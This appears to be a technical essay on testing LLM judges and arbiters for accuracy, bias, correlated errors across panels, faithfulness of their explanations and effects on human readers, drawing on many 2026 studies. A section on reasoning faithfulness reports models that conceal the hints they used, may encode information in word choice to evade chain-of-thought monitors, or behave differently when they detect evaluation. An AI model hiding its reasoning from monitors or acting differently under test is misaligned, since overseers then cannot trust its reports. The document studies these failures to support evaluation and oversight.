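One accuracy figure isn't enough to evaluate a judge. On a test set where 90 percent of outputs are valid, the lenient judge would be about 89 percent accurate while missing three quarters of the faults.

Judges also differ in which error they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed human-rights violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT raised false alarms more often. For the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65 percent of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct.

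Refusals should be reported in a separate column. Fanar's safety filter often refused to judge, disproportionately on responses that violated human rights. Dropping these cases makes the test set easier and the judge look better. If the deployed system allows an action whenever the judge returns nothing, a refusal on a dangerous case is a miss.

Judges do better when they have something to check an answer against. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had a language model grade answers to legal questions against official answers. The model agreed with human graders in 88.3 percent of cases. It accepted about 3 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 15 percent of the right ones, often because they left out some detail. The judges in *Beyond Consensus*, by contrast, accepted more than 75 percent of the invalid outputs. The tasks and models differ too, so the official answers probably explain only part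 of the gap.

Checking mathematical proofs is another task where verdicts can be scored, and the evidence for strong models is mostly encouraging. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models judged the correctness of proofs well. In its own trials, cheaper models, including GPT-OSS-120B, were too inaccurate or biased towards proofs from certain models. Better prompts can close some of that gap. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), specialized prompts brought the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Assigning partial credit is harder than judging correctness. When Ospanov and colleagues asked 20 models to grade proofs from 0 to 7, none matched the expert grades as closely as two human experts matched each other.

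An arbiter that reviews software agents can often check a claim, for example by running a test. The arbiter in the car has only two conflicting reports, so its developer can't assume that good results on tasks with checkable claims will carry over to driving.

### Repeat each case with the order and wording changed

The tester should next run every case again with irrelevant details changed, such as which report comes first or how long it is. If a case has only one right answer and the verdict flips, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A flip rate of 20 percent therefore means an average error rate of at least 10 percent over the two runs. This works even when the right answers are unknown, but a low flip rate does not show that the verdicts are right, because an arbiter that always accepts the lidar report never flips and may still be wrong most of the time.

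*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports such tests on eight judges: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 series. The tests used LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 deliberately misleading pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32.0 percent of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 11.7 to 14.7 percent of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Adding a fixed string of harmless padding produced a bias of 0.547 in the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 in the MiniMax models. The stronger judges were also less sensitive to granularity, or how finely a judge has to grade.

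Across the eight judges, higher accuracy went with fewer position flips (a correlation of −0.957), although this result covers one benchmark and only two families of models. No judge was free of bias. MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release, had the highest flip rate of its family at 14.7 percent, so on average it was wrong on at least 7 percent of the pairs. In nine comparisons between a MiniMax release and the one before it, none showed a significant gain in accuracy. No single judge was the best on every dataset either, so a team that replaces the model inside its arbiter has to repeat the whole test.

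Newer models have largely lost this sensitivity to order. Lukassen and colleagues compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also sent each original prompt twice without any change, because some models give different verdicts by chance. On one set of questions Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9 percent of its verdicts when nothing in the prompt had changed. The measure of bias is what remains after subtracting these chance flips:

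excess = share of verdicts that flip after the edit − share that flip on plain repetition

Swapping the answers gave an excess of 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 in 100 for the judges from 2026.

The newer judges still react to an emotional tone and to invented citations as strongly as the older ones did. Lukassen and colleagues had judges choose between a clear and a less clear solution to the same problem, both with the right final answer. The 2026 judges picked the clear one in 94 to 98 percent of cases, but the rate fell to 77 to 84 percent after the experimenters added padding or an emotional tone to one of the two. Some of the drop may reflect fair judgement, because rewriting a solution in an angry tone can also make it less clear. Judges may also be right to avoid a solution with an invented citation.

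The result of a test depends heavily on which answer the tester adds the cue to. The 2026 judges mark padded answers down, so a test that pads only the worse answer would make them look robust or even more accurate. An invented citation on the worse answer raised the typical decision model's accuracy from 66 to 81 percent, and the same kind of citation on the better answer lowered it to 41 percent. Decision models whose stated confidence was better calibrated were no less biased. When testing an arbiter, the tester should put each irrelevant change in the correct subsystem's report in half of the cases and in the other subsystem's report in the rest. The tester can reuse these edited cases to test the explanations.

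The software around the arbiter can also produce biases. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues let pairs of judges debate, and the accuracy of some pairs rose by about 30 points. But when the program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded "A", and it didn't log how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. If a car's software defaults to "trust the camera" whenever it can't read the arbiter's output, the test results will show a bias toward the camera that didn't come from the model.

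### Test the arbiter on conflicting sources

In most studies of LLM judges, the judge picks the better of two answers, but an arbiter has to decide which of two sources to believe. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* is the closest test of that task.

Each case concerns a risk between 0 and 1, such as the risk that a machine will fail. The model sees up to 16 minutes of readings and predicts whether the risk will be above or below 0.5 at the next time point. It also gets a second source that points to the opposite answer, usually a short text summary generated from a different series. A program generates all the evidence, so the experimenters know which source is right. The model may answer only "A" or "B", so it writes no explanation. The experimenters tested seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 cases in each of four settings.

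| Setting | How the sources differ | Source that is right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | Text against numbers, same period | Alternates | Qwen3 models follow the numbers, Llama and Mistral lean towards the text, Gemma is the most balanced |
| Recency | One source covers a later period | The later one | The cue that models follow most consistently |
| Reliability | One source has half its readings missing, or a note that its data were partly corrupted | The intact one | Larger drops in accuracy for most models |
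| Forecast | An outside tool contradicts the observations | The observations | The largest drops, with accuracy often near zero for Qwen3 and Gemma when the forecast comes last |

All the models were highly accurate when given only the correct source, so their errors came mostly from choosing the wrong source rather than from misreading the right one. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently better. In some settings accuracy fell well below 50 percent, which means the models were systematically following the wrong source.

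The experiment measured how well models follow recency and reliability separately, and never made a newer source compete with a more reliable one in the same case. It also did not test why models follow recency better. One plausible reason is that the time of a reading bears directly on a question about the next time point, while the reliability cue takes an extra step of reasoning. A series with half its readings missing still has enough left to show a trend, and a careful person might also keep trusting it.

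A second reason is that, in every setting, whatever came later in the prompt had more influence, whether or not it was newer. In a real system the newest message usually also comes last, so an arbiter can appear to favor newer messages for good reason when it is only reacting to their position. The tester can separate the two effects by putting the newest message first in half of the cases.

Tests with conflicting sources also reveal weaknesses that simpler tests miss. The experimenters changed which letter stood for "high" and which option came first. These changes moved the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 by about 1 point when it had text alone or numbers alone, but by 20 points when the two sources conflicted.

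The forecast setting is harsher than real life because the tool was always wrong. It is reasonable for a model to trust a tool that is usually accurate. However, the prompt stated that the tool had analyzed the same observations the model could see. An arbiter in a car must make a similar choice when the planner predicts a clear path but the raw laser returns show an object in it.

These models are small and had to answer without reasoning first, but newer experiments suggest that the problem is not limited to this setup. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 scenarios and swapped the track records of the competing sources. Among models that were almost equally good at recognizing the more reliable source, some hardly changed their choice after the swap, while others reversed it completely. An arbiter that correctly names the more reliable sensor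 may therefore still follow the other one.

Zhang and colleagues also found a simple fix that works for some models. Restating the facts in the prompt made two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models more sensitive to reliability. Adding a principle for weighing the evidence raised that sensitivity by 39 and 47 percentage points compared with a structured record of the evidence alone. A 9-billion-parameter model showed no comparable gain.

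Even a source that the prompt describes as useless can pull a model towards its answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a predictor's choice and its stated reliability. With four options, 25 percent reliability is no better than guessing, and 0 percent is a good reason to choose something else. Both models moved towards the predictor's answer at both levels, and they moved further at 1 percent than at 5 percent. A developer who writes "this sensor is currently unreliable" into the prompt has to test whether the sentence has any effect.

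Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked twelve models whether a supplied answer was valid and, in a separate trial, had them solve the problem with that answer in view. On one type of logic problem, models used 93 to 100 percent of the answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. Wrong answers were also more persuasive when they resembled errors the model tended to make itself. An arbiter may therefore be especially likely to accept the mistakes of a subsystem built on the same or a similar model, which is a particular concern for software agents because the agent and its reviewer can be closely related.

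### Agreement between judges is not accuracy

Known answers are hard to get, so teams often ask several judges and treat their agreement as a sign that they are right. Raina and colleagues could check this assumption because GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 rated the same legal explanations as the law students. They measured agreement among the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For thoroughness, the models' alpha was 0.41, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average rating, at 0.16 to 0.33.

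The models seem to share a standard that the trained student readers don't. But the students' alpha was only 0.09, even though 87 percent of their ratings were within one point of each other. Raina and colleagues attribute this to nearly all the ratings being near the top of the scale, where chance alone produces a lot of agreement. If so, the students' average is a poor measure of small differences in quality, and even an excellent judge's ratings might correlate weakly with it. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models rated badly, though it is a good reason not to substitute agreement for accuracy.

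Rao and Callison-Burch report more troubling results. From each of seven sets of graded texts, they took the 12 wrong verdicts about which Jev was most confident and checked how three LLM judges had decided the same cases. Of the 252 LLM verdicts, 242 (96.0 percent) matched Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, about 50.3 percent would have matched. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5 percent against an expected 47.9 percent. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated nearly as many of the errors.

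Some of these errors are debatable, because the human raters often disagreed with each other on the same items. Still, a second opinion is most valuable when the first judge is confident and wrong, but in these cases it nearly always confirmed the mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system in which a decision model passes its uncertain cases to an LLM judge. When that judge was one of the original three, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the most favorable threshold.

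Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it appears. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 percent of these. Nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right on about 99.99 percent of their unanimous verdicts. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

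### Calculate how many independent votes a panel contains

Error dependence is the tendency of several judges to be wrong on the same cases. A standard formula from survey statistics turns it into an effective number of votes. If each of n votes has the same variance, and any two of them have correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times the variance of one vote. An average of k independent votes has 1/k times that variance. Setting the two equal gives:

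effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges count as five independent judges if their correlation r is 0, and as one if r is 1. As the panel grows, the number of independent judges they are worth approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.7 even a thousand judges are worth fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 when they asked the same Qwen3 model repeatedly, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Using different models helps, but by less than the number of models suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured panels of open and frontier models. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shops.

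| Panel | Judges | Correlation r | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model asked five times (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | about 0.95 | 1.04 |
| One MiniMax model asked five times (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | about 0.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
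| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

Asking the same model several times barely helps. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3 to 48.2 percent, still below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

The three frontier models in the table were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Among frontier judges, errors were about as strongly correlated across companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

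However, Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number of votes does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. On one of their benchmarks, the three frontier models had 1.4 effective votes and reached 93.3 percent by majority vote. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and open models had 3.8 effective votes but reached only 91.5 percent, because the additional judges were weaker. On a second benchmark, about safety, the mixed panel reached 71.3 percent. The three frontier models reached 68.0 percent, and their majority vote was less accurate than their average member. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat all its members, but in Kohli's tests the best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset. A developer who wants to use several arbiters therefore has to compare their majority vote with the best single arbiter on cases with known answers.

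Correlated errors also affect how many cases an evaluation needs. In the open-model panel, Hossain and colleagues compared a statistical test that treats each vote as a separate observation with one that treats each case as an observation. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, only the vote-level test found a significant difference between two systems. If five arbiters each judge 200 recorded disagreements, the sample size is 200, not 1,000.

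## Test whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

An arbiter can reach accurate verdicts and still give false reasons for them. False reasons do harm when somebody uses them, for instance to decide which sensor to repair or to predict what the arbiter will do on another road. Reading an explanation doesn't show whether it is faithful, meaning that the evidence it names produced the verdict. Suppose one arbiter relies on the lidar because the object stayed in place over ten scans, while another relies on it because the lidar's message arrived last. Both output the same explanation, that the object stayed in place, which is true. Because their verdicts and explanations match, a tester has to change the scans or the message order and see whether each verdict changes.

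### Hold the evidence fixed and change something irrelevant

Tapwal and colleagues turn this idea into two conditions. Let X be the evidence, v the verdict and e the explanation, and let C be a cue with no bearing on the right answer, such as a label or a badge. Each verdict should be as likely with the cue as without it:

P(v | X, C) = P(v | X)

Explanations vary in wording, so the matching condition covers only features that a tester can measure, such as the length of the text or whether it praises one source's authority. If φ(e) is the value of such a feature, its average should not depend on the cue either:

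E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

An arbiter can meet one condition and fail the other. If a "certified" badge on the camera's report shifts the verdict in the camera's favour, but the arbiter still discusses image quality as before, it fails the verdict condition. If the verdict stays the same but the arbiter starts citing the camera's reliability, it fails the explanation condition and gives the reader a reason that did not affect the verdict.

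### An experiment with swapped labels

Tapwal and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr families. Each judge compared two summaries of the same document and could choose either one or declare a tie. In most of the experiments one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little real difference to find. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

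| Condition | What the judge sees besides the two summaries |
|---|---|
| No label | Nothing |
| True label | Summary 1 carries the label of an LLM, summary 2 that of an older program that extracts sentences |
| Swapped label | The same two labels, the other way round |
| Placebo badge | A credible-looking badge that carries no information |
| Late correction | Swapped labels at first, then the true labels after the verdict |

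(In the paraphrase pairs the "true" labels are true in name only, since an LLM wrote both texts.)

The experimenters also varied the judge's procedure. In the direct protocol, they asked for a verdict and a short explanation. In the structured protocol, they told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Under evidence locking, the judge had to write notes on each criterion and quote supporting passages before giving a verdict. It then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, without adding to them.

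Labels had a large effect on the direct judges. Without labels, Gemma chose summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 cases and summary 2 in 460. With the true labels, it chose summary 1 every time. Under the structured protocol, its ties fell from 840 without labels to 215 with them, and most of the lost ties became votes for the summary with the LLM label. Under evidence locking, its ties fell only from 937 to 925.

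The late correction gave the widest gap between the protocols. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed after the judge learned the true labels.

| Protocol | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 85 | 78 | 76 | 83 | 82 |
| Structured | 80 | 80 | 76 | 82 | 80 |
| Evidence locked first | 22 | 5 | 8 | 18 | 15 |

The rates count any change of verdict, whatever its direction, so they don't show that the judges moved towards whichever summary now carried the favored label. Mistral's results don't fit that reading. Under the direct protocol, it chose summary 1 in all 1,000 cases with the true labels and in all 1,000 with the swapped ones. If the late correction used the same pairs, a judge that was only following the true label had no reason to change its verdict, yet 76 percent of the verdicts changed. The correction itself may have worked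 as a hint that the earlier verdict was wrong. None of the five conditions includes a request for another verdict without new labels, so the experiment can't separate that pressure from the effect of the labels. In either case, an explanation that cites only the summaries can't account for the change, because the summaries stayed the same.

The low rates under evidence locking also need careful interpretation, because locked judges declared a tie in 82 to 94 percent of the unlabelled cases, while direct judges never did. A tie is usually right for near-identical summaries. But when a camera and a lidar disagree about a ladder, one of them is wrong, and an arbiter that declares a tie needs a fallback. Tapwal and colleagues do not report how often judges under each protocol picked the better summary when there was a real difference, so a team that adopts evidence locking has to run its accuracy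 tests again.

Explanations could lean towards the favored label even when the labels didn't change the verdict. When swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, about 43 percent of Mistral's explanations leaned this way, against 10 percent or less for Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr. The experimenters measured this using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to check which label's description each explanation was closer to. They also measured how far each explanation drifted from its unlabelled version, and got 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, two unrelated texts would score about 0.5, so these scores would make the paired explanations close to opposites. That is hard to believe of two short texts about the same summaries, so I would put little weight on these scores.

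### Why a list of criteria did not help

Judges told what to consider, under the structured protocol, revised their verdicts about as often as judges under the direct protocol and were the most easily swayed by style. When the experimenters padded one summary with redundant text, 9 to 14 verdicts in 100 moved towards it under the structured protocol, against 4 to 11 under the direct one and at most 2 with evidence locking. An assertive tone had nearly the same effect. Under the structured protocol, 48 to 70 percent of the explanations described the padding as a merit.

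One likely reason is that criteria such as completeness and fluency let a judge reward extra words. It can count padding as detail and an assertive tone as precision, and its explanation then looks more methodical than a bare preference would. The prompt also matters because the structured protocol, as printed, asks for the verdict before the explanation, so nothing forces the model to write an analysis that the verdict could depend on. Evidence locking does force this, and a redundant sentence gives the judge nothing new to quote in its notes. But the judge can still see the labels while it writes those notes, and they can influence which passages it picks.

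These results come from one task, summarization, and from small models well behind current ones. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and did not repeat the runs with other random seeds. The gap between 76 and 5 percent is too wide to be sampling noise in 1,000 pairs, but the differences between individual models may mean little. Nobody has shown that evidence locking works as well for a frontier model or for conflicting sensors. It takes little effort to try, though, and the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested still reacted to emotional tone and invented citations.

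### What stronger models leave out

Research on this problem began by planting hints in prompts. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a hint could steer a model's answer without being mentioned in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that those models disclosed using the hint in only 1 to 20 percent of cases. The paper also cites a later comparison of 12 open models, in which the faithfulness of their reasoning ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and depended more on how developers had trained the model than on its size.

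Written reasoning can mislead even when it doesn't leave out a hint. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other ways. A model may need to write the text to reach its answer even though the words don't describe its computation, or it may hide information in its choice of words. Testers can plant cues to reveal invented justifications. To find out whether the model needs the text, they can damage the reasoning and check whether accuracy falls, and to look for a hidden code, they can reword it. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) publishes results for a full set of such tests, so a team can't rely on the supplier's documents to establish that its arbiter's reasoning is faithful.

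Planted hints also become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint has nothing to disclose. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a different test. If an explanation gives the real basis of a decision, it should help an observer predict what the model will decide in a similar case. The observer makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

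gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An observer whose accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent with the help of a model's explanations has gained 9 of the 30 points available, a score of 30 percent. Mayne and colleagues used this score to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. Five models served as observers, some of them also among the 18. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11 to 37 percent.

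This is evidence that explanations carry information, but two further results limit it. First, the observers kept most of the benefit when they read an explanation from a different family of models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. Most of the value seems to come from a sensible account of the case, which any capable model could write, and a smaller part from information a model has about itself. Second, about 7 percent of the frontier models' explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were exchanged, it violated that principle by swerving into the men.

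The average also combines very different scores, such as 42.8 percent for predicting diabetes and 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas. A good result on one kind of disagreement is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another.

### Written reasoning tells more when the task requires it

If a model has to write out the steps to solve a problem, its answer depends partly on those steps, and it can't easily leave them out. Emmons and colleagues report this finding in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, which Davies and Bearman cite. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports it with measurements on a frontier model. In some of the tests, the experimenters planted a hint, and a second model read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. Across all the tests, the second model generally did better when the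 reasoning was longer. OpenAI also found no sign that GPT-6 Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text.

GPT-6 Astra needs written reasoning less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning was shorter, sometimes nearly empty, and less revealing overall. The gap mostly narrowed when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, but it did not in two groups of tests. In those groups, the planted information shifted the answers, while the reasoning offered what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". One group consisted of health questions involving a patient's opinion, and on those questions Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. Testers should therefore examine the text that operators and engineers will receive, since the hidden reasoning and the final explanation can differ in how much they disclose.

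Longer reasoning isn't necessarily honest either. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning to be longer on average. The two findings are compatible, because a model that reasons longer may reveal more in general even though its invented justifications are longer than its true ones.

An arbiter's stated reasons are more likely to have played no part in its verdict when the decision is easy. A strong model can probably choose between a camera and a lidar within a second without writing out its reasoning. It is more likely to need written reasoning for a long check of a software agent's actions.

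A model's stated confidence, like its stated reasons, can have little effect on its decision. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, deducted λ points for a wrong one, and gave 0 for declining. Answering scores better on average than declining only if the chance of being right is more than λ / (1 + λ), which is about 99 percent when λ is 100. The models hardly ever declined, however high the penalty. On a very hard exam, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67 percent, but at penalties of 10 or more its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence only about 26 percent of the time. An explicit instruction to use the confidence when deciding made almost no difference. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, an arbiter that writes "70 percent sure, so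 trust the camera" may not have used the 70 percent to reach its verdict.

### Run the test on an arbiter

As in the accuracy tests, the tester first reruns each recorded disagreement unedited to measure how many verdicts change by chance. The explanations need the same baseline because they can also vary between identical runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

Next, the tester swaps the names of the subsystems, which must carry no information. The tester can call them "unit A" and "unit B", describe how each one measures, and swap only the letters. The verdict should favor the same evidence before and after the swap. Swapping "camera" and "lidar" would not be a fair test because the two sensors fail in different ways, which is a good reason for an arbiter to treat them differently.

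Next, the tester adds a placebo certificate, such as a line stating that a report "meets internal format standard 7", to the report that the arbiter rejected in the unedited run. A real safety certificate would be unsuitable because it would be evidence. The tester checks whether the verdict changes and whether the new explanation mentions the certificate. In a separate run, the tester adds the certificate to the accepted report instead, to see whether the explanation becomes more favorable to that report's source while the verdict stays the same.

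The last edit removes the evidence that the explanation cites. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks of this kind, in which a model names the words its answer depends on and then answers again without them. The results varied greatly with the model and the dataset. A faithful arbiter will rightly keep its verdict if the remaining evidence supports it, so the tester should use only cases where the remaining evidence favors the other subsystem. A gap in the input can also affect the arbiter regardless of what was removed, so the tester should remove a similar amount of uncited evidence in a separate run and compare the results.

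Here is an invented example with 200 disagreements, of which 120 are suitable for removing evidence.

| Edit | Cases | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 6 (3%) |
| Names swapped | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Placebo certificate on the rejected report | 200 | 46 (23%) |
| Uncited evidence removed | 120 | 12 (10%) |
| Cited evidence removed | 120 | 78 (65%) |

Swapping the names changes 4 more verdicts than plain repetition does, which could easily be chance. The certificate changes 40 more than repetition does. If only 3 of the 46 new explanations mention the certificate, and chance accounts for about 6 of the changes, then the certificate changed the verdict in roughly 37 cases without being mentioned in the explanation. The simplest fix is to remove such lines from the input before it reaches the arbiter.

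Removing the cited evidence changed far more verdicts than removing other evidence, so the explanations do contain information about what the arbiter relies on. But 42 of the 120 verdicts stayed the same after the cited evidence was removed, even though the remaining evidence pointed the other way. An engineer could use these explanations as leads, but not as a record of why the car acted as it did. The team could then add evidence locking and rerun all the tests in the table, along with the accuracy tests.

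Even if no verdict changes in 200 cases, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as about 1.5 percent, which is a lot if the arbiter handles thousands of disagreements a day. The tests also cover only the cues that somebody thought to try. An arbiter that always follows the lidar and always writes the same sentence meets both invariance conditions, and only removing evidence reveals the problem. Removing evidence can show that the cited evidence affected the verdict, but not that nothing else did, or that the evidence worked in the way the explanation describes. Mayne and colleagues also saw occasional signs that models detected they were being evaluated, and such a model may behave differently on the road.

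A verdict can be wrong even when its explanation is faithful. Gilpin's monitor approved a hamburger crossing the street, citing a link from food to animal. It would have passed a test that removed this link, because without it the monitor would have rejected the scene.

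## Test what the explanation does to the people who read it

Even a faithful explanation can lead its readers to make worse decisions, such as a safety driver not braking when the arbiter is wrong. The team can't tell from the text alone how often this would happen, so they have to observe readers making decisions.

The basic experiment gives two groups of readers the same cases and verdicts, but shows the explanations to only one group. The tester counts how often each group accepts right verdicts and how often it corrects wrong ones. The two counts are kept separate because a single accuracy figure can make a harmful explanation look good. If an arbiter is right 75 percent of the time, and readers accept 70 percent of its right verdicts and correct 40 percent of its wrong ones, the readers are right 62.5 percent of the time. An explanation that led them to accept every verdict would raise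 their accuracy to 75 percent, even though they would no longer correct any errors.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as a behavior, separate from the trust people feel. They also note that accepting a system's verdict doesn't always show reliance, because the reader might have reached the same decision alone. Testers can therefore ask for each reader's own decision first and count how many people switch after seeing the verdict. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a version that shows the AI's prediction and its explanation in separate stages, so testers can measure the effect of each. But the extra stages make readers think more than they would at work, so the final test should copy the conditions in which people will read the text.

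### Ratings of trust or satisfaction measure something else

Ratings are much easier to collect than decisions, but people give decent ratings to text with almost no content. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave one group of participants an "explanation" that only restated the AI's verdict and its certainty. They rated its usefulness at 4.70 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.98 and 5.12 for two kinds of real explanation. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reviews similar findings, including an experiment in which buttons that only appeared to control a social media feed increased people's trust in the system.

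People can also rate the worse design higher. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that making people think before they accept the AI's suggestion reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked it less. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites this result along with earlier work by Buçinca's group in which subjective ratings did not predict how well people decided.

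*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes how an explanation comes across to people from whether it helps them reach their goal. Gilpin's convincingness ratings measured only how explanations came across. A team that wants to know whether its explanations help people catch errors has to count the errors those people catch.

### An experiment with photographs and specifications

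In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closely resembling the arbiter's situation. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times: from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. The combined assessment served as the advice, and it was right in 75 percent of cases, according to three car experts.

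Every participant saw the photographs, the specifications and the advice for 16 cars. Half of the participants also saw explanations. Half of those who saw explanations, and half of those who didn't, also saw the separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. This gave four groups of 60 people. The table shows how each addition changed their decisions.

| Addition to the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected |
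|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate assessments, all cars | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Separate assessments, where the two agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Separate assessments, where the two disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

Explanations made people accept more right advice (p = 0.007), while the drop in corrections was not significant (p = 0.515). The odds of a correct decision were about 16 percent higher with explanations, but most of this came from people agreeing more often with a system that was usually right. The gap between the shares of right and wrong advice that people accepted grew from 9.9 to 12.3 points, a change well within chance. Every group did worse than the 75 percent they would have scored by always following the advice. Participants were right 61.8 percent of the time with neither addition and 66.9 percent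 with both.

Showing the separate assessments had a worse effect. People accepted more right advice but also corrected significantly less of the wrong advice (p = 0.040). The whole change came from cars for which the photograph and specification assessments agreed. Participants seem to have taken this agreement as a sign that the advice was right, although Mishra and colleagues had picked the cars so that the advice was equally accurate either way. Agreement would often be weak evidence in practice too, since one model made both assessments.

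An arbiter that runs only when subsystems disagree corresponds to the table's last row, where the separate assessments changed almost nothing. So telling a safety driver that the camera and the lidar disagree may not make the driver more careful. In this experiment, nobody told participants what a disagreement meant, and it wasn't a sign of bad advice. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining why the two sources differ instead of presenting each case separately, but they have not tested this.

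The experiment was also too small to show that explanations don't reduce error correction. It included 480 decisions on wrong advice with explanations and 480 without. A tester would need about 7,000 decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the correction rate from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, even if all the decisions were independent. Detecting an 8-point drop would take about 560 per group. Since a good arbiter is rarely wrong, the tester should include more wrong verdicts than the arbiter normally produces, with the same share in both groups, and then use the arbiter's actual error rate when weighing benefit against harm. Too many wrong verdicts would make readers suspicious and distort the comparison.

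### Calculate whether the extra acceptance is worth it

Making readers more compliant can still be worthwhile if the verdicts are usually right. Let q be the share of verdicts that are right, g the rise in acceptance of right verdicts, and d the drop in corrections of wrong ones. Accepting a right verdict instead of overruling it gains G, while accepting a wrong one instead of correcting it costs L. The average effect of the explanation per verdict is:

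effect = q × g × G − (1 − q) × d × L

This is positive when:

L / G < (q × g) / ((1 − q) × d)

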